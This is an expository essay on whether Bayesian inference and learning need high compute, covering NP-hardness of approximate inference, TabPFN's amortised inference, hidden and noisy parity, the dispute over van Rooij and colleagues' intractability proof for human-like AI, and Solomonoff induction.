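Some networks suit this approach very well. *Inference in Multilayer Networks via Large Deviation Bounds* considers networks in which each variable has many parents. Such networks tend to have high treewidth, which rules out exact inference, but the influences of the many parents average out. The paper uses this averaging to compute upper and lower bounds on the probabilities, and proves that the two bounds converge as the number of parents grows, so larger problems of this kind are easier to approximate.

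### More samples don't add data

Computing more samples from a posterior gives a more precise estimate of it but adds no data, though samples and data are easy to confuse. Suppose that 14 out of 20 patients recover after a treatment. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the recovery rate has a mean of 68% and a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. A million draws from that posterior will estimate its mean to within about a hundredth of a percentage point, but its standard deviation will still be about 10 points. Halving that standard deviation takes about four times as many patients. Faster computers help with this only indirectly, for example by processing records that nobody has had time to read.

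### Approximation can be as hard as the exact answer

Each of these methods fails on some problems, and a method that works on all of them is very unlikely to exist, because Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even approximate inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. They considered two kinds of approximation, both NP-hard, which Huggins (2013) sets out in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. An absolute approximation of a probability *p* lies between *p* − ε and *p* + ε. A relative approximation lies between *p*/(1 + ε) and *p*(1 + ε), which is more demanding when *p* is small.

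A fast method for absolute approximation could be used to solve puzzles like those in the last section. A network can encode such a puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables and a final node that is true only if every condition holds. Once a program enters as evidence that this node is true, the posterior covers only the puzzle's solutions. Suppose the method can then estimate the probability that the first variable is "yes" with an error of less than one half, so it could be off by 49 percentage points. If the estimate is above one half, the true probability is above zero, so at least one solution has "yes". If the estimate is one half or less, the true probability is below one, so at least one solution has "no". The program fixes the variable to that value and repeats the process for the next one, solving the puzzle after *n* estimates.

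This is consistent with the Monte Carlo formula, which holds for predictions made without evidence. Here the evidence may have a probability of 2^-*n*, and a rejection sampler would have to find a solution by chance. Methods that use random numbers and occasionally fail don't avoid the difficulty. Huggins explains that if such a method were fast, random methods could solve every such puzzle quickly, which complexity theorists have good reason to doubt.

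The puzzle network depends on strict rules, with each node that checks a condition being true with probability 0 or 1. For networks without such extreme probabilities, Dagum and Luby (1997) found a fast random method that gives a relative approximation, described in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*. The method requires a limit on how much a variable's parents can change its probabilities. This limit applies to the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities that each value of a variable can have over all the settings of its parents. The largest such ratio in the network must grow no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

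In the car example, a flat battery raises the probability of dim lights from 0.2 to 0.9, a ratio of 4.5, and lowers the probability of bright lights from 0.8 to 0.1, a ratio of 8. If a flat battery always dimmed the lights, the second ratio would be infinite and the guarantee would no longer hold. A small probability does not by itself weaken the guarantee. For example, a fault whose probability is one in a million whatever the state of the other parts has a ratio of 1.

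The amount of evidence also matters. A sampler that weights its runs multiplies one factor for each observation, so with twenty observations like the headlights, one run may weigh 8^20, or about 10^18, times as much as another. In practice, the method suits problems with real randomness and a modest number of observations. Much of medicine and engineering fits that description better than sudoku, chess or mathematical proof, where the rules are exact. This limits how far premise 3 can rely on sampling.

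*Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) uses results of this kind against a common argument in cognitive science. Many researchers model perception and reasoning as Bayesian inference, and when critics object that the brain couldn't carry out the computation, they reply that it approximates. The letter is about finding the most probable explanation of some observations. Finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest is NP-hard. So is finding one whose probability is at least *q*, for any fixed *q* between 0 and 1, even when *q* is only 1%.

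Kwisthout and colleagues argue that approximate methods often work well in the laboratory because researchers run them on the kinds of input for which the problem is easy. They recommend finding out which restrictions make it easy, and give bounded treewidth as an example. But bounded treewidth also makes the exact answer feasible to compute, so approximation adds little in that case.

That seems right about worst cases, but the letter's title is too strong. Dagum and Luby's condition doesn't depend on treewidth, so there are networks on which approximation is fast and no fast exact method is known. In 2015, Kwisthout wrote that it was unclear whether approximating the most probable explanation becomes tractable under different conditions from computing it exactly. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) took up the corresponding question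 for posterior probabilities, where researchers knew much less about approximation than about exact methods.

### How few samples a decision needs

An agent choosing an action may need only a rough idea of the probabilities. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, calculated how much worse decisions become when they depend on only a few draws from the posterior. Suppose a driver can take the bridge or the tunnel, and the posterior probability that the bridge is faster is 70%. A driver who knows this takes the bridge and is right 70% of the time. A driver who instead draws one possible state of the traffic from the posterior and acts on it is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

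With more draws, the driver goes with the majority. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely to come up, Vul and colleagues' formula gives these averages:

| Draws per decision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% |
| 1 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 70.0% |
| 5 | 71.4% |
| 99 | 74.8% |
| Full posterior | 75% |

The first draw provides two thirds of the possible improvement. By comparison, the statisticians whom Vul and colleagues cite recommend from a hundred to several thousand draws to describe a posterior.

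Draws also take time that the agent could use for further decisions. If a mistake loses as much as a success gains, it is best to take one draw whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing. If mistakes carry no penalty and a draw takes as long as the action itself, it is best to guess without drawing, because even one draw per decision halves the number of decisions the agent can make. People seem to behave somewhat as if they take few draws. When they are told that a cake has been in the oven for 45 minutes and asked for its total baking time, their answers vary from person to person about as much as draws from the posterior would.

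These figures assume that all mistakes are about equally serious. A driver who imagines one crossing of an icy bridge will overlook a one in a thousand chance of a fatal crash 999 times out of 1,000. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* suggests that people's tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme events may be a sensible use of limited time. Someone who can consider only a few possibilities may make better decisions by considering the extreme ones more often than they occur.

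Vul and colleagues also assume that the agent can draw from the posterior. For the puzzle network, a single draw is a complete solution, so needing only one draw still means solving the puzzle. Their result reduces the number of draws but not the computation each draw requires, which is what the hardness results concern.

### Paying for inference in advance

Amortised inference uses a lot of computation to train a model once on a class of similar problems. The model then returns an approximate posterior for each new problem in a single fast pass. Learned weather models similarly use heavy computation in training to make later forecasts fast. The clearest Bayesian example is TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data.

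For example, a network can be trained to predict coin tosses. In each exercise, a program picks a coin's bias at random between 0 and 1 and tosses the coin four times. The network receives the first three results and outputs the probability that the fourth is heads. Its penalty is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the result that occurred. Over millions of exercises, when exactly two of the first three tosses are heads, the fourth is heads 60% of the time. The average penalty in these cases is lowest if the network outputs 60%, which is also the answer that Bayes' rule gives. The network therefore learns to give the Bayesian answer, though nobody has programmed it to sum over the possible biases.

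For a table, the network receives rows with known labels, *D*, and a new row *x* whose label *y* it has to predict. The ideal answer averages over every process φ that could have generated the table:

$p(y|x,D) = \int p(y|x,\phi)\,p(\phi|D)\,d\phi$

*Seldon TFM family* (2026), which describes a more recent set of such models, calls this integral intractable for any realistic prior. The training avoids computing it. Unlike rejection sampling, the training also wastes no runs, because the data each exercise produces serve as the evidence for that exercise. Errors arise because the network then has to generalise from the tables it has seen to new ones.

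Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained TabPFN on about 100 million synthetic tables. To make each table, their program drew a random diagram of causes and effects, attached a random function to each arrow (such as a small neural network or a decision tree), and sent random noise through the diagram. It then picked some nodes as columns and one as the label to predict. Training took two weeks on eight RTX 2080 gaming graphics cards.

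Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On the 29 that involved sorting rows into classes, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and beat every rival method, even after four hours of tuning the rivals' settings. On a scale where the best method for each dataset scores 1 and the worst scores 0, it averaged 0.939, against 0.822 for a tuned version of CatBoost, a leading program based on decision trees. The scale exaggerates small differences in accuracy. TabPFN also used a graphics card while its rivals ran on eight processor cores, though Hollmann and colleagues report that a card didn't help the others.

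Training on eight cards for two weeks takes about 2,700 card-hours. If this saves four hours per dataset, the total savings match the training time after roughly 700 datasets, ignoring the difference in hardware.

The savings are smaller when one table is used for many predictions. With 10,000 rows and 10 columns, TabPFN took 0.2 seconds to predict a single new row, while CatBoost, once fitted, took 0.0002 seconds. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that speed comparisons have to account for this, because TabPFN takes in the table and makes the prediction in the same step. Prior Labs, the company that now develops TabPFN, has reduced the problem with a method, described in its *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), that converts the model's predictions for a given table into a small conventional model that responds far faster and keeps most of the accuracy.

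Later versions also accept much larger tables. The figures come from Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), except the 50,000-row limit for TabPFN-2.5, which the company gave when it released that version.

| Version | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v1 (2023) | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN-v2 (2025) | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 (2025) | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 million |
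| TabPFN-3 (2026) | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53–58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 (2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on seven benchmarks, but also that carefully tuned conventional neural networks still do better on very large tables, on predictions about later dates, and on groups missing from the training rows, such as a new hospital. Above 128,000 rows, the running time grows with the square of the number of rows, so a table with ten times as many rows takes a hundred times as long. Results from outside the company are more mixed. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) found no general advantage over older methods on medical records.

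The synthetic tables act as the prior. *Survival In-Context* (2026), which adapts the method to predict survival times, calls the prior its central modelling assumption. If a real table is unlike any the network was trained on, there is no reason to trust the answer, but the network still returns one just as quickly. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tries to detect such cases. Training in advance doesn't get around Dagum and Luby's theorem either. If a trained network could quickly give accurate answers for every Bayesian network, it could also solve every puzzle of the kind described above, and complexity theorists doubt that even unlimited preparation could make that possible.

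### Near-exact inference over a neural network

Ordinary training gives a neural network one set of parameters. A Bayesian would average the predictions of all possible sets, weighting each by its posterior probability. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) came as close to this as anyone had for networks of practical size. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that follows the slope of the posterior to make long moves, and ran it on 512 of Google's specialised AI chips. For a small network that recognises objects in tiny pictures, drawing a single set of parameters took tens of thousands of passes through the training data, while ordinary training takes a few hundred in total.

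The averaged predictions were more accurate than those of a normally trained network or an ensemble of several such networks, but they were worse on blurred or noisy pictures. Later that year, Izmailov and other colleagues explained why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. If a pixel is black in every training picture, the data contain no information about the weights attached to it, so the posterior leaves them at random values from the prior. When noise brightens that pixel, those random weights make the prediction worse. Ordinary training usually shrinks such weights towards zero. Computing the posterior almost exactly, on hundreds of chips, did not correct for a prior that was poorly suited to the task.

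Amortised inference has since reduced the compute needed for small problems. The first TabPFN was trained partly on tables generated by random neural networks, so a single pass through it approximates an average over many possible networks without sampling weights. This works for tables, but developers of large image and language models still rely on a single set of weights. The figure of 512 chips comes from one method on one problem, and nobody has proved that a good average over a network's weights must take that much compute.

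## What it means for a task to need high compute inherently

A task inherently needs high compute if no method can do it with less. To prove this about averaging over a neural network's weights, someone would have to rule out every method that uses little compute, including those nobody has thought of yet. Finding one such method would disprove it. The answer also depends on what counts as doing the task, so the claim has to specify which inputs a method must handle, how accurate it must be and how often it may fail.

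People say a task inherently needs high compute on four grounds. Mathematicians may have proved it, either unconditionally or by assuming that some conjecture is true. Researchers may have tried for years to find a fast method without success. Or the evidence may cover only one family of methods, in which case another kind of method may be fast.

### Proofs that need no conjecture

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem in 1965, which shows that some problems need more time than others, whatever program is used. One example is deciding whether a given program, when run on its own text, prints "no" within 2^*n* steps, where *n* is the length of the text. A computer can answer this by running the program for that long. Suppose a shortcut program always gave the right answer in far fewer steps, and we ran it on its own text. If it prints "no", it has done so within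 the limit, so the right answer was "yes". If it prints "yes", it hasn't printed "no", so the right answer was "no". The shortcut is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

Chess is a less artificial example than the question about programs. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that, when chess is generalised to *n* by *n* boards with more pieces on larger boards, working out who wins from a given position takes exponential time. They showed how to translate any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time into a chess position. The question about programs is such a problem, so a fast method for chess on large boards would also answer that question quickly, which is impossible.

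Computer scientists sort problems like these into classes. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. NP contains those whose solutions it can check that quickly, and EXPTIME contains those it can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than 2 raised to a fixed power of *n*. Every problem in P is also in NP. Every problem in NP is also in EXPTIME, because a computer can check all the candidate solutions within that many steps. The time hierarchy theorem implies that P and EXPTIME are different, so NP must differ from at least one of them, but nobody has proved which.

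Even these proofs cover only programs that don't use random numbers. Most researchers expect that random numbers wouldn't help much, but nobody has proved that either. The chess result also requires games that can last exponentially many moves. In ordinary chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. If large boards had a similar rule, with a limit that grew as a fixed power of *n*, the proof would fail and the hardness of chess would again depend on a conjecture.

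### Conjectures and long experience

Most hardness results for Bayesian networks depend on P ≠ NP or on the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis. Hardly anyone expects P to equal NP, so people treat the results that need only P ≠ NP as settled for practical purposes.

The conjectures also leave open how many steps a task needs. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, puzzles with *n* variables and three variables in each condition need at least *c*^*n* steps, but *c* could be any number above 1. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* steps, while the best known general methods take about 1.31^*n*. With 100 variables, that reduces about 10^30 steps to about 5 × 10^11, which a graphics card could do in a fraction of a second. The hypothesis would still hold if *c* were 1.01, and a puzzle with a thousand variables might then take only 21,000 steps.

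Some problems lack even a conditional proof of this kind. A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. Computing the string takes far less than a second, but nobody knows a practical way to find a file that produces a given string. The obvious method, guessing, takes about 2^256, or 10^77, tries. A million graphics cards, each making 10^15 guesses a second, would need about 10^48 years.

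Anyone can check a guess by running the hash function once. If P equalled NP, hash functions could therefore be inverted quickly, at least in the sense that the time would grow slowly as the strings got longer. A proof that hash functions are hard to invert would also prove P ≠ NP. The reverse doesn't follow, because P ≠ NP only means that some cases of some problems are hard, while a hash function has to be hard to invert for nearly every input.

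The evidence that it is hard to go from a hash back to a file is that cryptographers have tried to break such functions for decades, and nobody has come close to doing this for SHA-1 or SHA-256. They have made progress on the easier problem of finding two files with the same hash. SHA-1, an older function, was designed so that this would take about 2^80 tries, but in 2017 researchers found such a pair with the equivalent of about 2^63, which is over a hundred thousand times fewer.

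### Worst cases, large sizes and real problems

A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast method fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare or may never come up. For example, a puzzle is easy if each of its conditions involves only two true-or-false variables. The condition "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true, which may force the value of a third variable, and so on. A program can follow these chains and quickly find a solution or a contradiction. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve puzzles with hundreds of thousands of variables, even though no known method can solve some puzzles with only a few hundred.

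We can also infer little about a problem of fixed size from results about growth. A method that takes *n*^20 steps counts as fast, but with 100 unknowns it takes 10^40 steps. Ordinary chess has between 10^44 and 10^45 legal positions, so a finite table of the right move in each one exists in principle, and looking up a move in a table is quick. Nobody can compute or store that table, but the theorem about large boards doesn't rule out a small program that plays perfectly on the standard board.

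*10 quick takes about AGI*, a blog post, concludes that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because an AI could exploit some regularity in the case at hand, accept an approximation, or avoid the problem altogether. The post contains a good example of this, perhaps by accident. In it, a language model has to continue a text in which a string of 64 digits and letters is followed by the words "is a SHA-1 hash of the following preimage". A SHA-1 hash has only 40 such characters, and the string is actually the hash of the first block of Bitcoin's public ledger, which uses SHA-256. Nobody can invert SHA-256, but anyone who recognises the string can look up the block.

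The post's conclusion is too broad, though. Approximation and random methods don't remove worst-case hardness in general, as Dagum and Luby showed for Bayesian networks. Cryptography also relies on problems that seem to be hard for nearly every input at the sizes people use. A commenter on the post grants that some encryption may withstand even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would limit the superintelligence much, because it could attack the computer instead of the encryption. The commenter also points out that people design processors even though trying every arrangement of the parts would be hopeless.

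The strongest evidence that a task needs high compute therefore doesn't always cover the tasks that matter in practice. The proof that chess needs high compute applies to enormous boards that nobody plays on. SHA-256 protects passwords today because it appears to be hard, although this has not been proven.

### Hidden parity

Suppose a lamp is connected to 10 of 100 switches and is on whenever an odd number of those 10 are up. A learner has to work out which 10 matter from examples, each showing a random setting of all the switches and whether the lamp is on. Computer scientists call the general problem, with *n* switches of which *k* matter, learning a sparse parity.

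It is also a problem of Bayesian inference. Every set of ten switches has the same prior probability, and each example rules out about half of the wrong sets. With 100 switches there are 1.7 × 10^13 sets, so about 44 examples can in principle narrow them down to one or a few, and several more would leave only the correct set. The table assumes a graphics card that can test 10^15 sets per second, which is generous.

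| | 100 switches | 1,000 switches |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of ten switches | 1.7 × 10^13 | 2.6 × 10^23 |
| Examples needed in principle | about 44 | about 78 |
| Time to test every set | 0.02 seconds | 8 years |
| Steps for Gaussian elimination | about 10^6 | about 10^9 |

Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving several equations at once, avoids testing the sets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if switch *i* matters and 0 if it doesn't, and use arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, since only odd and even count. Each example then gives an equation. Suppose there are three switches:

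- Up, up, down, and the lamp is on: $s_1 + s_2 = 1$
- Down, up, up, and the lamp is on: $s_2 + s_3 = 1$
- Up, up, up, and the lamp is off: $s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0$

Adding the top and bottom equations cancels $s_1$ and $s_2$ and leaves $s_3 = 1$. The middle equation then gives $s_2 = 0$, and the top one gives $s_1 = 1$, so the lamp depends on switches 1 and 3. With *n* switches, this method takes about *n*^3 steps and about *n* examples. That is more examples than the minimum, but a home computer can easily solve the case with a thousand switches.

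### Why neural networks find parity hard

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the average error on a batch of examples. This works well when a nearly right guess does better than a completely wrong one, but on parity both do equally well. For example, if a guess includes nine of the ten right switches and one wrong one, its predictions are correct when the wrong switch and the missing one are in the same position, which happens half the time. A guess with no correct switches is also right half the time.

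*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains how this leads to a lower bound in the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. In this model, the learner queries averages instead of seeing individual examples. It can query the average of any quantity that depends on an example, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and the answer may be off by up to τ.

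Different parities are uncorrelated with each other, so the squares of a quantity's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ^2 of the correlations can then be larger than τ. For every other set of switches, the same answer would do whether or not that set was the right one. One query can therefore test only about 1/τ^2 sets, and a learner that makes *T* queries needs

$\dfrac{T}{\tau^2} \gtrsim \binom{n}{k}$

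where the right-hand side is the number of possible sets, which grows roughly as *n*^*k*. If answers may be off by 0.01, each query tests at most 10,000 sets. The learner then needs about 2 billion queries for 100 switches and 3 × 10^19 for 1,000. Asking for more precise answers reduces the number of queries, but estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ^2 examples, as with the Monte Carlo method, so the total work hardly changes.

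A gradient is an average over examples, so gradient descent is normally subject to this bound. But Barak and colleagues note that gradient descent can learn parities efficiently with very precise gradients and a network designed for the purpose. Gaussian elimination isn't subject to the bound, because it combines individual examples.

Barak and colleagues tested how close ordinary training comes to the bound. They trained fifteen network designs on problems with 10, 20 or 30 switches, of which 2, 3 or 4 mattered. With a suitable step size, every design solved every size of problem within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 attempts. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of *n*, with a larger power for larger *k*, as the bound would suggest. In most runs the error stayed near one half for a long time and then suddenly fell to zero.

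The weights on the relevant switches had been growing all along, too slowly to affect the error. A random search sometimes succeeds almost immediately, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs, which suggests that the network was not just guessing until it got lucky. For one kind of network, they show that the first gradient differs between relevant and irrelevant switches by an amount on the order of *n*^−(*k*−1)/2. Detecting a difference that small takes about *n*^(*k*−1) examples, which is only slightly fewer than the number of sets.

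The problems in these experiments were tiny, with at most 27,405 possible sets, which any computer could test in a moment. The number of steps also grew faster than the original pattern once *n* was larger. Nobody could run the experiment with ten relevant switches out of a thousand, so we expect trouble there because of the lower bound.

### A lamp that flickers

Gaussian elimination is much less useful if some of the examples are wrong. Suppose the lamp flickers, so that each example has a probability *p* of showing the wrong state. A sum of *m* equations is correct only if an even number of them are wrong, which has probability

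$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2p)^m$

With 100 switches, elimination typically adds up about 50 equations to find each unknown. If one example in ten is wrong, each answer is correct 50.0007% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

A learner can keep drawing new batches of examples and running elimination on each until one batch has no errors. It can recognise success because the right set of switches also predicts most other examples. With 100 switches and 10% noise, about one batch in 38,000 has no errors, so this takes about 4 × 10^10 steps, which a home computer can do. With 1,000 switches, only about one batch in 10^46 has no errors, and testing all 2.6 × 10^23 sets would be far quicker. But with 1% noise, about one batch in 23,000 has no errors even with 1,000 switches, and elimination is feasible again.

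Whether noise makes elimination impractical depends on the amount of noise and the size of the problem. As *n* grows, any fixed amount of noise eventually does. Barak and colleagues report that researchers believe every method for learning noisy sparse parities needs a number of steps that grows as *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*, even if the noise is very slight. Michael Alekhnovich first stated this as a conjecture in 2003, and several encryption schemes depend on it.

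Noisy parity is an awkward example for the optimistic view. The hypotheses are simple, the prior is uniform, and a modest number of examples determines the posterior, yet nobody knows how to compute it quickly. It is less clear whether such problems matter for intelligence. Barak and colleagues leave open whether tasks such as understanding language or writing programs contain parity-like searches.

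### Is learning to behave like a human intractable?

A much stronger claim about intelligence comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that building a machine with human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable. Their argument has five premises:

1. Human behaviour results from some computation, so a program that reproduces it exists.
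2. Building human-like AI from data means finding a program of limited size that behaves approximately as people do, given samples of their behaviour in different situations.
3. No fast method can solve an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance.
4. A fast method for building human-like AI would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance.
5. Real engineers face a harder task than the idealised one in the proof.

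Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys", which may look human but don't come close to human behaviour when tested rigorously. They argue that the same applies to separate abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, so engineers can't avoid the problem by building the mind one piece at a time.

They grant the existence of a suitable program for the sake of argument. They also give their imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, perfect data and any method of learning, present or future. The program she has to find needn't be good. Suppose a situation *s* is described by *n* bits, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of those that a person might show in that situation. The program *A* has to satisfy

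$\Pr\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \ge \dfrac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$

The fraction is the success rate of random choice, and ε(*n*) can be as small as 1 divided by a fixed power of *n*. For example, if 3 out of 1,000 behaviours are suitable, random choice succeeds 0.3% of the time. With *n* = 1,000 and ε = 1/*n*^2, a program that succeeds 0.3001% of the time is good enough. Dr Ingenia's method may even fail to find such a program most of the time.

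In Perfect-vs-Chance, a source produces strings of *n* bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to tell which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so premise 3 depends on the usual conjecture that even randomized algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems quickly.

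Van Rooij and colleagues connect the two problems by treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. They run the supposed method for building human-like AI on samples from the source, test the resulting program on new samples, and repeat this several times. If a perfect program exists, the method should eventually find one that beats chance, and if none exists, it can't, so the outcome solves Perfect-vs-Chance.

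Guerzhoy (2024) objects to this step in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a fast program could imitate. A method that works on human data may fail on samples from these other sources. The proof does hold if the method must work "regardless of the distribution", as the appendix by van Rooij and colleagues requires. But it then concerns learning arbitrary functions from examples, which computer scientists have known to be hard since the 1980s.

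To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human-like AI in it with sorting the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that sorting these photographs is intractable, though neural networks learned to do it well in 2012. It would show the same of learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which is a trivial task. He compares the argument to calling a particular puzzle intractable because puzzles are hard in general, when every condition in that puzzle might involve only two variables, which can make it easy to solve.

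One possible defence of the proof is that its sources aren't completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to generate the samples. Guerzhoy replies that this condition still allows far too many sources. A fast program can generate hashes, for example, and nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything so hard to predict. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the pictures people look at contain edges and objects.

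A learning method can be built to use such patterns. Computer scientists call this an inductive bias. Gaussian elimination is an extreme case, since it assumes that the labels are parities and is useless if they aren't. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language, reported that van Rooij presented the theorem in a lecture as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and an inductive bias is such an assumption.

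Premise 5 fails for the same reason. Perfect data make Dr Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to handle every possible source makes it harder. Guerzhoy points out that the theorem therefore doesn't give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

The program only has to meet a very low standard, which also counts against the conclusion. Suppose one situation in a hundred is a greeting. A program that returns greetings and otherwise acts at random beats chance by nearly one percentage point, about ten thousand times the margin in the example above. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail to meet even their low standard, but this is hard to believe of language models, which predict what people write far better than chance. A low standard makes a theorem about all possible sources more impressive, but it also makes the formal problem look easy for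 human behaviour in particular.

The dispute therefore depends on premise 4, specifically whether human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst source in the proof. To repair the argument, someone would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and prove that the description contains a known hard problem. Guerzhoy considers the idea that people can follow almost any procedure, at least with pen and paper. A clerk could take a secret list of ten columns in a table and report whether each row's total over those columns is odd or even. If the clerk sometimes made mistakes, predicting the reports would be the noisy parity problem.

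But other people couldn't predict the clerk's reports either, so a machine that failed to predict them would hardly be less human. If the data included the clerk's working, the problem might become easy. Guerzhoy argues that anyone who leaves out such information has to explain why the resulting problem is interesting. Even then, the clerk's reports would be a small part of human behaviour, and a program could do well on the rest.

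Van Rooij and Guest have since repeated their conclusion that human-like cognition is out of reach for machine learning. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* also describes their warning to psychologists that AI models can't replace an understanding of human thought. That warning may be sound even without the theorem, since a system can imitate behaviour without working the way a mind does.

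They are also right that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees. But people who expect it soon are forecasting from the progress they see, which doesn't require a proof that some method must succeed. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is easy to learn. Human brains do learn it, which suggests that a learner with the right head start can, but this doesn't show how much computing it would take to find that head start.

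## Problems where the data suffice but no fast method is known

In the short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a Bayesian superintelligence that watches the world through a webcam. He writes that it would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still favour Newton's simpler theory. A single frame might be enough if it showed how a blade of grass bends. Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what anyone can infer, since one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, but he thinks human scientists come nowhere near that limit.

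The number of bits is not the problem. An uncompressed frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds over 7 million bits, and a program that states the law of gravity would be far shorter. But the bits help to choose between two theories only if the theories predict different pixels. For theories $h_1$ and $h_2$ and frames *e*, Bayes' rule gives

$\dfrac{P(h_1|e)}{P(h_2|e)} = \dfrac{P(e|h_1)}{P(e|h_2)} \times \dfrac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$

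If both theories predict the same pixels, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the frames don't change the odds.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the apple is such a case. Newton's theory holds that all masses attract each other, but two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do so with a force of about 3 × 10^-12 newtons, billions of times weaker than a gentle breeze. In ten seconds, each would move about a nanometre, while one pixel covers perhaps a millimetre. (titotal's own figure is about a tenth of that, because the calculation leaves out the division by the apple's mass.)

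Theories simpler than Newton's also explain the fall. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 10^25 times heavier than anything in the picture. Einstein's predictions for the apple differ from Newton's by only about one part in a billion. To tell the two theories apart, astronomers had to measure effects such as how far starlight bends when it grazes the sun, which is about one two-thousandth of a degree.

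If Yudkowsky means that the frames would make general relativity probable, titotal's objection is decisive. If he means only that the machine would have the theory on its list of hypotheses, the claim is nearly trivial, because his ideal reasoner has every computable theory on its list before it sees any frames.

### Bayesian inference over all programs

That ideal reasoner is Solomonoff induction, which takes every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data. Suppose we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of getting a particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$, and this is its prior probability. If *x* is the data so far, written as a string of binary digits, the total weight of the programs that fit it is

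$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}$

where the sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*. To predict the next digit, we compare *M* for *x* followed by 0 with *M* for *x* followed by 1. After 0101010101, a program that repeats "01" forever is shorter than one that prints these ten digits and then switches to zeros, so it has more weight.

No program can calculate *M* exactly. Suppose one could. We could then write a second program that always prints whichever next digit has the lower weight. Each digit it prints at least halves *M*, so after *n* digits *M* is at most $2^{-n}$. But the second program is also one of the programs in the sum, so if it is 10,000 bits long, *M* can never fall below $2^{-10{,}000}$ for the digits it prints. These two bounds contradict each other after 10,001 digits, so the first program can't exist.

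The underlying obstacle is that some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them all. A time limit removes this obstacle, but the programs must still be enumerated, which is already hopeless at 100 bits, or about a dozen typed characters. *That Alien Message* describes the ideal as a formalism that would take infinite computing power.

### Missing data and missing compute

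*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a blog post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, distinguishes between lacking the data to answer a question and lacking the time to compute the answer. If we know only that the first of someone's three siblings is male and the second is female, no amount of thinking will tell us the sex of the third. By contrast, a map and a list of cities contain everything needed to find the shortest route through all the cities, but finding it may take far too long. The post argues that even if three video frames did determine the law of gravity, working it out would take many steps, and a machine could skip steps only by using knowledge it already had.

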